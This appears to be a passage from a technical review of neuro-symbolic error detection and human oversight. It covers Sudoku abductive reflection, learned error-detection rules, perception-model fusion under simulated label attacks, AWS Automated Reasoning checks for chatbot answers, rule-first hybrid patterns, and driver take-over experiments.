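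In a completed Sudoku grid, no digit may appear twice in a row, column or 3×3 block. If a network puts two 7s in one row, this rule proves that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. Abductive learning, a family of neuro-symbolic methods, searches for a set of cells to erase so that a solver program can refill them and make the whole grid satisfy the rules. An 81-cell grid has 2^81 possible sets, far too many to search.

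Hu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection*, replaced this search with a learned guess:

1. The network converts the puzzle into an internal representation.
2. One output layer uses this representation to propose a digit for every cell. A second layer marks each cell as 1 (probably wrong) or 0 (keep).
3. The program erases the marked cells.
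4. The solver refills them in a single run.

Nobody has to label the cells that deserve a mark. During training, the program gives a grid one point for each row, column and block without duplicates, and ten more if the whole grid obeys the rules. It then rewards marks that improve the score:

reward = consistency after erasing the marked cells − consistency before

Erasing every cell would remove every duplicate, so training also needs a reason to mark few cells. A parameter C sets the share of cells that the system should keep:

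penalty = (C − share kept)² if the share kept is below C, otherwise 0

With C = 0.8, marking 20% of the cells incurs no penalty and marking 30% incurs a penalty of 0.01. Hu and colleagues added the penalty to limit the solver's work, but it resembles a budget for human review.

The reward misses errors that break no rules. For example, swapping all the 4s and 7s in a correct grid produces one that still obeys every rule but no longer solves the puzzle. Training on consistency alone does not reward the system for marking any of the swapped cells.

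On 1,000 test puzzles, the full system got 97.4% of grids entirely right, compared with 55.6% for the same simple network without marks or a solver. But the solver alone got 100% right and took only about 5% longer, so ordinary Sudoku doesn't need a network. With a much slower solver, the marks cut the total time by 70%. The test shows that the marks were accurate enough to guide repairs.

A harder version supplies the puzzle as 81 images of handwritten digits, with 0 for a blank, so the solver needs a network to read them. With an image classifier that was right on 99.6% of digits, the solver completed only 67.8% of grids correctly. If its errors were independent, a classifier with that accuracy would read all 81 images correctly in just 72% of puzzles. Abductive reflection with a pretrained image network completed 93.5% of grids correctly.

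### Why low confidence was a poor guide

Hu and colleagues then tested whether low confidence could replace the learned marks. They kept the same network, rules and solver, but erased the cells where the network's confidence was lowest.

| Approximate share of output kept | Grids right with low-confidence marks | Grids right with learned marks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77.2% | 95.8% |
| 70% | 70.1% | 94.5% |
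| 80% | 64.3% | 93.5% |
| 90% | 52.1% | 91.2% |

These results are for the image version. Another table in the appendix gives 95.9% instead of 94.5% for the learned marks at the 70% setting, a difference smaller than the typical variation between runs.

Marking 20% of the cells by confidence found 83% of the network's errors, while random marking would have found about 20%. The learned marks found 99%. The gap between 83% and 99% matters because one remaining error can leave the solver without a solution. If a grid contained five errors, a detector that found each independently would find all five 39% of the time with 83% recall and 95% of the time with 99% recall.

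Hu and colleagues explain the poor placement with an example from ordinary Sudoku. Some solutions in the data had a 7 in the top-left cell and a 4 in the third row and third column. No rule links those two digits, but the network had apparently learned the pattern. When it put a wrong digit in that second cell, its confidence in the correct 7 also fell, so the confidence threshold marked the 7. The learned detector was trained on the rules rather than on which digits tend to appear together in solutions.

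This explanation is plausible, but one grid can't show how often it applies. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, an untrained program that marks every cell involved in a duplicate. Testing it would show how much learning adds to a plain rule check.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. These do little harm here because the solver can usually restore a digit that the system erased needlessly, but they would be a bigger problem for an operator. If the network gets five cells wrong and the system marks 16, at least 11 of the marks are false alarms.

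### How a program learns error detection rules

Sudoku has a complete set of rules, but most tasks don't. The error detection rules described in the theory of detection need only past cases with known answers and a list of candidate conditions that people supply. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, introduced the method. Lee, Ngu and colleagues (2024), in *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach*, restate its learning algorithm, which works on one class at a time:

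1. The designer sets ε, the most recall that the network may lose on this class if the system discards the flagged answers.
2. The program drops every condition that would exceed this limit by itself.
3. From the remaining conditions, it selects the one that catches the most wrong answers.
4. It keeps adding the condition that brings the total of wrong answers caught highest, as long as the whole selection stays within the limit.

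The limit translates into a number of cases:

right answers flagged ≤ ε × number of true cases

In the earlier example, the network made 1,000 positive calls, 900 of them right, and there were 1,125 true cases. With ε = 0.04, the rule may flag at most 45 right calls. Suppose there are three candidate conditions, and no call meets more than one.

| Condition | Wrong calls flagged | Right calls flagged |
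|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 10 |
| C | 28 | 46 |

Condition C exceeds the limit. The program selects A and then B, which together flag 70 wrong calls and 40 right ones. Discarding all 110 raises the network's precision from 0.90 to 0.966 and lowers its recall from 0.80 to 0.764. The flag has a precision of 64% and a recall of 70%.

Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, argue that a detector should aim to detect errors well, not to improve the network's precision. Their algorithm therefore maximises the F1 score of the flag itself:

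F1 of the flag = 2 × wrong calls flagged / (all calls flagged + all wrong calls)

Conditions A and B together have an F1 score of 140/210, or 0.67. Adding C raises the score to 196/284, or 0.69, so this algorithm would select all three. The flag would then catch 98 of the 100 errors but mark 184 calls. An operator would have to review 74 more calls to find 28 more errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do and how much time the reviews take, which F1 doesn't measure.

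### Movement tracks and metal prices

Xi and colleagues applied the rules to networks that sort movement tracks into classes. The rules' conditions came from domain knowledge and other models. The system changed flagged answers to "unknown" and could then assign a new class. Shakarian and colleagues report that correction restored less recall on this task, which had five classes, than on metal prices, which had two. An answer known to be wrong has four possible replacements when there are five classes, but only one when there are two. Shakarian and colleagues also mention an experiment by Xi and colleagues in which rules learned from a small amount of data from a new distribution were effective.

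Lee and colleagues predicted spikes in the prices of cobalt, copper, magnesium and nickel. They defined a spike as a price more than two standard deviations above or below its 20-day average. The data covered 2020 to 2023, with 716 to 1,039 daily prices per metal, and they tested on the last 40% of each series.

The conditions here were the answers of other networks. From 744 candidates, the researchers kept the 200 with the best F1 scores in training, and the algorithm chose among them. If the main network predicted no spike but any selected condition indicated one, the system changed the answer to "spike". The table shows the main network with the highest F1 score for each metal.

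| Metal | Precision before and after | Recall before and after | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.83 |
| Copper | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.77 |
| Magnesium | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Nickel | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.60 |

The gains came almost entirely from recall. For cobalt, the figures imply that about three-quarters of the changed answers were right. The rules had no effect on some networks with high precision and very low recall. One cobalt network, for example, stayed at a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.19.

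### Image hierarchies

Kricheli and colleagues used networks that give each image a broad label and a specific one, such as "tank" and "T-72". If a network labels an image "T-72" but not "tank", one of the labels must be wrong. Their algorithm learned from past errors which pairs of labels conflict, and it recovered most of the true hierarchy without being given it. Other conditions for detecting errors came from weaker networks trained on the same images and from classifiers that each recognise a single class.

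The flags were tested on 1,621 images of military vehicles and on selections of 50 and 36 classes from two standard photo collections. An image counted as an error if either label was wrong. The table gives the flags' F1 scores. The last column gives the F1 score that a detector would get by flagging every image, calculated from the networks' error rates.

| Data set | New algorithm | Earlier algorithm | Neural error detector | Flag every image |
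|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | at least 0.63 |
| ImageNet50 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 | at least 0.25 |
| OpenImage36 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.64 | at least 0.59 |

Kricheli and colleagues describe the improvement as significant on all three datasets, but on military vehicles the new algorithm beat the earlier one by only half a percentage point. On OpenImage36, the new algorithm did only slightly better than flagging every image, because the network gave the wrong specific label to 42% of them. The ImageNet50 result is the most persuasive, since errors there were much rarer.

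A plain conflict check would have missed most of the classification errors in the study. On military vehicles, the specific label was wrong in about 740 images, but the two labels broke the true hierarchy in only 126, so even a perfect hierarchy check would have found at most 17% of the errors. The maximum was about 8% on ImageNet50 and 7% on OpenImage36. Most errors did not break the hierarchy, as when a network mistakes a T-72 for a T-80 but still correctly labels it a tank.

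An F1 score of 0.83 requires a recall of at least 71%, so most of the detected military-vehicle errors did not break any rule of the hierarchy. The extra networks presumably detected most of these. The results are good evidence for learned error detection but much weaker evidence for using logical conflict to trigger human oversight.

The researchers also retrained the networks with the recovered hierarchy as a soft constraint. On military vehicles, the accuracy of the specific label rose from 54% to 62%, and the number of conflicting images fell from 126 to 87. After retraining, a hierarchy check could catch at most 14% of the errors, down from 17%.

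### Reconciling several perception models

A network trained in clear weather may fail in fog, and the rules learned from its past errors may fail too. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this risk by combining six networks. Each had learned to find pedestrians, vehicles, construction and nature in simulated aerial images of a city under a single condition: rain, snow, fog, falling leaves, dust or clear weather. The 15 test sets mixed these conditions.

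In this system, an inconsistency means that the accepted predictions assign different classes to one object. For example, the fog network may label an object "vehicle" while the rain network labels it "construction". Learned error detection rules first remove suspicious predictions. The program then accepts or rejects each network's predictions for each class, which gives 24 yes-or-no choices. It keeps as many predictions as it can while holding the rate of inconsistency below a limit, δ. If an object still has several labels, the program uses the one predicted with the highest confidence.

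An exact version of this method had the highest or joint highest F1 score on all 15 test sets. On average, its F1 score was 13.6% higher and its accuracy 16.6% higher, in relative terms, than the best single network's. Scores remained low in severe weather, and on one of the hardest sets F1 rose only from 0.18 to 0.21. The researchers used the ground-truth labels to match predictions that referred to the same object. A deployed system would have to do this matching itself, and its mistakes would create false conflicts.

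Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, repeated the test with newer networks and removed the need for hand-designed conditions, such as whether a pedestrian stands on a street. For each network and class, the program groups the embeddings of training examples into three clusters. It then estimates the probability of an error from a new object's distances to the clusters of all four classes. With this single type of condition, the final F1 scores came within 0.002 of those obtained with the hand-designed ones.

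The learned and hand-designed rules produced similar final scores but flagged mostly different predictions. On one test set, both kinds of rule flagged 405 predictions, while 3,347 triggered only the learned condition and 4,921 only the hand-designed ones. Combining the two did not improve the final F1 score, and it would give an operator more than twice as many flags to review as the learned condition alone.

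The 2026 study also simulated an attack. For a chosen share of the objects, the attacker made three of the six networks give the same wrong label. The table shows average F1 scores across the 15 test sets.

| Objects attacked | Best single network | Plurality vote | Consistency method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Without an attack, a simple vote among the networks that had detected an object worked just as well. Voting had done badly in 2025, with F1 scores between 0.05 and 0.39, so how well it works depends heavily on the networks and on how the program counts votes. Under the strongest attack, the consistency method did clearly better than voting but still lost a third of its score. The simulated attacker changed labels directly, whereas one who altered the image might also change the image's embedding, which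 could mislead the error detector.

The method relies on conflicts between networks, so it could not help when they agreed. In a separate test, one network used ordinary aerial images and another used infrared. Both were trained on paired views of the same scenes, and their inconsistency rate was only 0.0002. The combined system scored 0.672, slightly below the infrared network alone at 0.680, and still missed about 42% of the objects. As in the theory of shared errors, agreement between similar networks was weak evidence that they were right.

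### What a call to an operator would require

These systems mostly repair or discard answers automatically. Abductive reflection refills cells, the metal-price system reverses predictions, and the perception system drops labels. Most of the published scores therefore measure the repaired output rather than the flags that an operator's workload depends on.

The 2026 perception study is a partial exception, because it reports the error detector's own performance. Its average precision was 0.74 and its average recall 0.19. If 1,000 predictions contained 300 errors, the detector would flag about 77 predictions, 57 of them correctly, and miss 243 errors. Precision ranged from 0.61 for the snow network to 0.88 for the clear-weather network, so a team would need to measure performance separately for each network, in the conditions of actual use. It would also need to check a random sample of unflagged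 cases.

The team should then compare the operator with the automatic repair, not with the original network. In the cobalt test, an analyst who reviewed every changed prediction would improve the results only if they were right on more than about three-quarters of them. In Sudoku, people would be most useful on the grids the solver can't complete. The published accuracy counts only fully correct grids, so it doesn't separate these visible failures from grids that obey the rules but are wrong.

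Reviewers who can check only some of the flags also need them ranked. The metal-price rules give a yes or no without a probability, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge as a shortcoming. Developers could rank the flags by how often each condition was right in the past, but they would need to check those rates on new data, because a program that picks the best conditions from 200 will pick some that were right only by chance.

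The flag also has to arrive in time for the operator to respond. In the 2026 study, the exact consistency method took 264 to 349 seconds per test set and chose which predictions to accept across the whole set at once. A faster approximate version took 1.4 to 3.0 milliseconds per object, but its average F1 score under the strongest attack was 0.37, compared with 0.42 for the exact method. These times exclude the networks' processing and the operator's response.

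## Tests of language models paired with rule engines

The monitors described so far check labels, boxes and numbers, which a program can compare with a rule directly. A rule engine can't evaluate the sentences a language model writes, so another program, usually a second language model, first has to translate them into logic. That program can also make mistakes, so an apparent conflict may mean that the answer, the rule or just the translation is wrong.

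### From a sentence to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. The documentation page AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* follows one claim through the process. A full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot answers that the employee is eligible. The policy contains this rule:

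if full-time and months of service > 12, then eligible for parental leave

A language model translates the exchange into premises and a claim:

premises: full-time = true, months of service = 18

claim: eligible = true

The next step uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The premises and the rule are compatible with "eligible" but not with "not eligible", so the claim must be true and the verdict is "valid". If the chatbot had refused the leave, the verdict would be "invalid", which is a conflict. If the premises and the rule were compatible with both answers, the verdict would be "satisfiable", which resembles the "unknown" result in the road sign example.

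If the employee had written "2 years" and the translator had recorded 2 months instead of 24, the real conflict would go undetected, because the rule implies nothing about someone with two months of service and a wrongful refusal would count as satisfiable. Recording 10 months as 120 would create a false conflict, because the solver would mark a refusal as invalid although the rule allows it. AWS therefore advises developers to spell out such conversions in each variable's description, and calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

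### How often translations fail

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists several ways language models mistranslate text into formulas. They misuse the formal language, claim more than is in the text, fit the formula to common cases, or leave parts out. Some sentences are also ambiguous, so they have no single correct formula.

Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, measured how accurately language models translated problems from FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems in everyday language with reference formulas. A translation counted as correct only if a solver found it logically equivalent to the reference. The best model without special training, Qwen3-14B, got 43% right at the first attempt. A smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task got 44%, or 55% when one correct translation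 in ten attempts was enough. The scoring was strict and the models were small, and a current frontier model would probably do better.

Even the examples that teach a model to translate can contain errors. In the prompt that Hou and colleagues print, one premise describes a woman as "either a student or unaware that caffeine is a drug, but not both", but its formula requires both or neither. The next premise is mistranslated in the same way. The two errors cancel out, so the example's conclusion follows from the formulas as it does from the text. With only one error, it would not follow. A solver can't find such errors by checking for contradictions, because the formulas don't contradict one another.

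One safeguard is to turn formulas back into text, translate that text into logic again and compare the two formulas. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a program that does this. The formulas were logically equivalent for 135 of 144 software requirements, and one round of repairs fixed the other nine. But the comparison can miss an error in the first translation. If "2 years" has become 2 months, the new text will also say 2 months, and the second formula will match the first.

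Rules that a model has translated from a policy document also need checking. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that at least one formal rule covers each relevant requirement. It adds that a failed check may come from a translation error or an ambiguity in the policy.

Even moderately reliable translation can produce many false alarms. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and that 10% of the translations are faulty, whether or not the answer is right. The solver flags only the wrong answers, and all of them, when the translation is correct, but flags 30% of answers, right or wrong, when it is faulty. It then raises about 75 flags, 28 or 29 of them on right answers that were mistranslated.

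### Comparing repeated translations

Automated Reasoning checks reduces this risk by having several language models independently translate the same text into formulas. A solver can tell whether two formulas mean the same thing even if they look different. The service's confidence score is the share of models whose translations are equivalent, so it measures agreement about the translation, not the probability that the chatbot is right.

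The developer sets a threshold for this agreement. Suppose four of five models translate "2 years" as 24 months and the fifth translates it as 2. The majority translation scores 0.8, so it would get a definite verdict at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The system adds a finding called "translation ambiguous" for any translation that scores below the threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer but more reliable verdicts and sends more cases back as ambiguous.

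Agreement among translations may be weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. In a separate test with lower scores overall, Hou and colleagues grouped ten translations of each problem by meaning. Choosing from the largest group gave the right formula 25.9% of the time, compared with 24.1% for a random choice. The right formula was in one of the two largest groups 30.6% of the time, almost as often as it was anywhere among the ten (31.5%). All ten translations came from one small model, so they probably shared more errors than translations from several models would. Still, the result suggests that showing a person the two leading interpretations could be more useful than automatically accepting the first. Amazon's service returns up to two competing interpretations, with scenarios that show how they differ.

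The table lists the service's verdicts. AWS writes its recommendations for developers and mentions asking the user for clarification, but it doesn't mention a human reviewer. The last column is therefore an inference from what each verdict leaves unresolved.

| Verdict | Meaning | Action AWS recommends | Case for calling a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the claim | Send the answer and log the proof | Weak, unless part of the text was not translated |
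| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | Block the answer or have the model rewrite it | Moderate, mainly if rewriting fails |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Ask the user, add the missing conditions or add a caveat | Moderate, if the user can't supply the missing fact |
| Impossible | The premises or rules contradict one another | Check the input, then the policy | Strong, since the policy may need repair |
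| Translation ambiguous | The translating models disagree | Ask the user or improve the variable descriptions | Strong, since a person can read the original text |
| Too complex | The service could not process the input | Shorten the input or simplify the policy | Strong, if the answer matters |

The service reports the most severe finding as the overall result, and it ranks "translation ambiguous" as more severe than "invalid". In the five-model example with a threshold of 0.5, the majority translation might prove the answer wrong while the minority translation made the overall result ambiguous. An application that reads only the overall result would then miss a proven conflict.

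A "valid" verdict also covers only the text that the service translated. AWS gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note entitles them to submit homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but that warning helps only if a person or program reads it.

Solvers can settle disagreements between models as well as check their agreement. In *FregeLogic at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo combined five language-model classifiers that judged whether arguments were logically valid. When the classifiers disagreed, the case went to a solver instead of a person, and the system scored 94.3%. This works because the structure of a formal argument determines whether it is valid, but a solver can't settle a dispute about what an employee meant.

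### What Amazon claims

AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow business rules in its announcement *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), but its documentation acknowledges that the translation step may contain errors. The guarantee applies to the solver's step and holds for the answer only if the translation is right.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Amazon's paper on the service, reports soundness above 99% on the company's benchmarks and almost no false positives, meaning answers that the service wrongly calls valid. A service could achieve this by calling very few answers valid, so these results don't show how many correct answers would be sent to a reviewer. Independent measurements are hard to find, and a company that uses the service would have to test it on its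 own policies. AWS recommends testing the rules with generated scenarios and the translation with realistic questions and answers.

### Letting the rules decide first

Another design consults the model only when the rules don't decide the case. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) calls it "Division by Competence", one of 13 patterns in its catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules. The rules are applied first and have three possible results. A result of true or false decides the case. Unknown, unclear and conflicting cases go to a model or a person.

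The catalogue's example is university admission. The rules admit Nora, who has a certificate of advanced English, and reject Tomas, who failed the requirement. Yara's file contains a score from a different English test, and the rules produce no decision. A language model rates her file as likely, unlikely or unclear, and an admissions officer receives the file with the model's reason attached as a note. The model's rating does not determine the outcome. If the call to the model fails, the officer still receives the file, with a note about the failure.

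Handschuh and colleagues insist that the gate must never be the model's own confidence, which is what the confidence cascades between language models described earlier use. If the same kind of verdict recurs, people can turn it into a new rule, so the share of cases that need a model should shrink over time.

The pattern is limited as a conflict detector because the model never assesses cases that the rules have decided, so it can't expose an outdated rule. An organisation could fix this by having the model also assess a random sample of decided cases. The printed program also doesn't fully implement the pattern. It counts a file as decided if the rules either admit or reject the applicant, so a file would never reach the officer if the rules did both.

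The only evidence for the pattern is one demonstration run. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that no measurement isolates the pattern, and they recommend that a future test report the share of cases handed on, the accuracy of the rules' decisions and the cost per decision. Such a test should also measure whether the officer decides better with the model's note than without it.

Researchers have tested related designs, including a triage system in which rules choose each interview question and a model interprets the replies. On synthetic interviews of 4 to 96 questions, the combined system decided all 770 runs correctly. A model applying the same rules by itself got 31 of 60 runs right at 96 questions. In a test with 14 simulated telephone callers, the model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and the combined system in only 243. After the researchers fixed a single fault in how the model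 judged replies, the combined system got 278 right, and 199 of 200 with new callers. The system sends unclear replies to a person, but the researchers did not measure what that person would do.

Another pattern, "Fail-Safe Union", gets separate verdicts from the rules and the model and applies the stricter one. If the model fails to answer, the system holds the case for a person. The catalogue cites a hackathon project that tested this on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which should not have been paid. The model alone paid 178 of those 300, the coded checks alone paid 89, and the union paid none. The union held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2. In a blind test, run before the team added further checks, the union paid 29 of 600 bad invoices. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the project's files and did not rerun the tests. The results suggest that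 rules and models can miss different errors, but the approach suits only tasks in which a needless delay does far less harm than a wrongful approval.

### Rulemapping and hate speech

*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* divides the work within each case. It applies section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred, to social media posts. In simplified form, a post is illegal if all three of these conditions hold:

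- It incites hatred or calls for violent or arbitrary measures.
- It targets a protected group, a section of the population, or a person because they belong to one.
- It is suited to disturbing the public peace.

The language model answers yes or no for each element, guided by legal commentaries and court decisions, and the fixed logical tree combines the answers. In the paper's example, a post calls for ethnic Germans to be "wiped out and replaced". The post meets the first two conditions but, on the paper's reading of the law, not the third, because members of the majority don't face a realistic threat of exclusion. The tree therefore returns "not illegal".

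Two paid lay annotators labelled the 1,000 German posts used in the test, and the main results use the 868 posts on which they agreed. One baseline gave the model the same legal guidance and described the logic in words, but left the verdict to the model. The other gave it only a short instruction. The table shows precision and recall for the verdict "illegal", not for a conflict flag.

| Model | Tree: precision / recall | Long prompt | Short prompt |
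|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

The tree raised precision for every model and kept recall above 0.80 for the first three, which the abstract highlights. With GPT-5 mini, the tree missed 86% of the illegal posts. A single wrong "no" on a required element prevents the tree from finding a post illegal. If a model recognises each of three required elements 80% of the time, independently, it will recognise all three only 51% of the time.

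Results were weaker on a subset of 102 posts labelled by a legal expert. GPT-4o with the tree found 8 of the 9 illegal posts but also flagged 5 legal ones, a precision of 0.62. Nine illegal posts are too few to rank the models reliably. The paper's author is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, so this isn't an independent test. The person who built the tree refined it on about 50 pilot cases, which may have given the tree an advantage over the prompts.

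The study's scores allow a rough estimate of how well disagreement would work as a trigger for human review, although the study did not use it that way. The scores imply that about 80 of the 868 posts were illegal. With GPT-4o, the tree made about 27 errors and the short prompt about 131, so the two methods must have disagreed on between 116 and 158 posts. The tree was wrong in 5% to 17% of those disagreements, so a person who reviewed all of them would mostly confirm the tree's verdict. The paper instead suggests using a prompted model as a first screen, the tree as a second, and an expert for the posts that remain.

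### HAIMEDA and the expert who signs the report

The HAIMEDA system helps an expert write damage reports on medical devices. Sigloch and Benzmüller built it with a sworn German expert witness, whose confidentiality duties require the software to run locally (*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, 2026).

Before HAIMEDA's language model writes a chapter, symbolic rules check whether the input contains enough information. One rule accepts either full technical identification of the device or a combination of device category, damage description and responsible party. Afterwards, HAIMEDA compares the text with the source material. It checks dates, numbers and identifiers by pattern matching, which accepts a date in a different format but flags a serial number that ends in the letter O instead of a zero. It compares whole statements using a combination of five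 similarity measures. The system shows discrepancies to the expert, who must approve the report.

The researchers tested each component 100 times, using correct statements, deliberately inserted errors and texts with information removed.

| Component | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Input rules | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
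| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | 72% | 65% |

Exact comparison still missed 17% of the invented dates, numbers and identifiers. Sigloch and Benzmüller note that the results depend on how well the patterns cover the domain. As with translation into logic, a program has to extract an item from the text correctly before comparing it.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate, although the tests included correct statements. If invented statements are rare, like the unsafe driving plans discussed earlier, the expert's workload depends heavily on that rate. Checking the statements took an average of 16.6 seconds per chapter, which is acceptable for a written report but far too slow for a car.

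The expert then wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. Total working time fell by 30%. Writing time halved and document research took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. The comparison covered the whole system, so it doesn't show whether the extra review time went on false alarms, on real errors or on reading unfamiliar text.

The time saving comes from one expert and six reports, so it is at best a rough indication. Sigloch and Benzmüller did not assess automation bias, and they did not report how many flagged errors the expert corrected or how many errors remained in the signed reports. Those counts matter because a reviewer can notice an error without correcting it.

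## Controlled experiments with people called on to intervene

Flagging a case for a person helps only if that person decides better than the machine would have alone. Experiments on people's decisions after such a request have mainly studied drivers prompted to take back control of an automated car and reviewers checking a machine's answers. The requests in these experiments don't come from conflicts between a network and a rule, so the results show how people respond to a request for help, whatever caused it.

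### How long drivers take to respond

Take-over time is the time from the car's request to take over, or from the event that should prompt the driver to act, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The average take-over time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres.

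The averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds across conditions. Drivers within a condition also differ, especially where the average is long. The task explains much of the range. Drivers who only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while a group that saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20.

Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence of what causes a delay. The table shows the average differences.

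| Change in conditions | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| The driver has more time before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| The driver holds a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| The driver's eyes are closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| There is other traffic | +0.49 s |
| The driver does a visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s |
| The driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
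| The car issues a request instead of leaving the driver to notice | −0.58 s |
| The driver takes over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| The request uses sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The rows on closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each rest on five or fewer experiments. Age had no consistent effect.

Zhang and colleagues explain the slower take-overs in the first row by noting that drivers who have time to spare use it, for example to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. Take-over time therefore reflects what drivers choose to do as well as how quickly they can act.

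An allowance of 2.72 seconds isn't safe either. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that take-over times typically have a long tail, so a fair number of drivers need much longer than average. Published averages also leave out people who never react. If 18 of 20 volunteers respond after 2.7 seconds on average and the other two hit the obstacle without reacting, the reported average is still 2.7 seconds.

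Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a general time budget, because crashes may come from extreme cases such as a sleeping driver. They summarise two earlier reviews that give figures. According to one, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, 10 seconds is adequate. A car that reads a speed-limit sign from 60 metres away at 50 km/h passes it 4.3 seconds later, so the road sign conflict would leave less time than either figure.

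Some real cars give drivers far less time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests in which one car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. Even the fastest average response among the 520 conditions took longer than that, so a driver who waited for either car's request would almost certainly be too late.

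### Reacting is not the same as understanding

A driver can respond to a takeover request without knowing why the car issued it, so the first touch of the controls shows little about whether the driver has understood the situation. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* measured reaction time up to the moment the driver pressed a "takeover" button. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), drivers had eight seconds to regain control by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button.

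In the statistical model by Zhang and colleagues, high urgency shortens the estimated take-over time from 3.43 to 2.15 seconds, with other conditions held constant. But they also cite experiments in which short time budgets and heavy mental workload produced fast, hazardous responses, such as severe braking or steering. An operator under time pressure may therefore score well on speed while making poor decisions.

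The clearest evidence of a gap between seeing and understanding comes from Volvo Cars' test-track experiments in Sweden on drivers who supervised highly reliable automation. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiments. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses video to analyse the responses of 76 of these drivers.

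For 30 minutes, each driver supervised a car that followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and seemed to drive itself, though a safety driver controlled it from the back seat. Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object about three seconds away, either a garbage bag or a car-shaped balloon. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object.

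All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road over the last two seconds. The object had also been briefly visible from a crest in the road about 11 seconds before the car reached it. But most of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road during the preceding half hour, so they can fairly be called attentive only in the final seconds.

After the drive, each driver rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the object. Drivers with high and low trust first looked surprised at almost the same point, typically about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but those with high trust steered later. They typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered, and a third never put their hands on the wheel.

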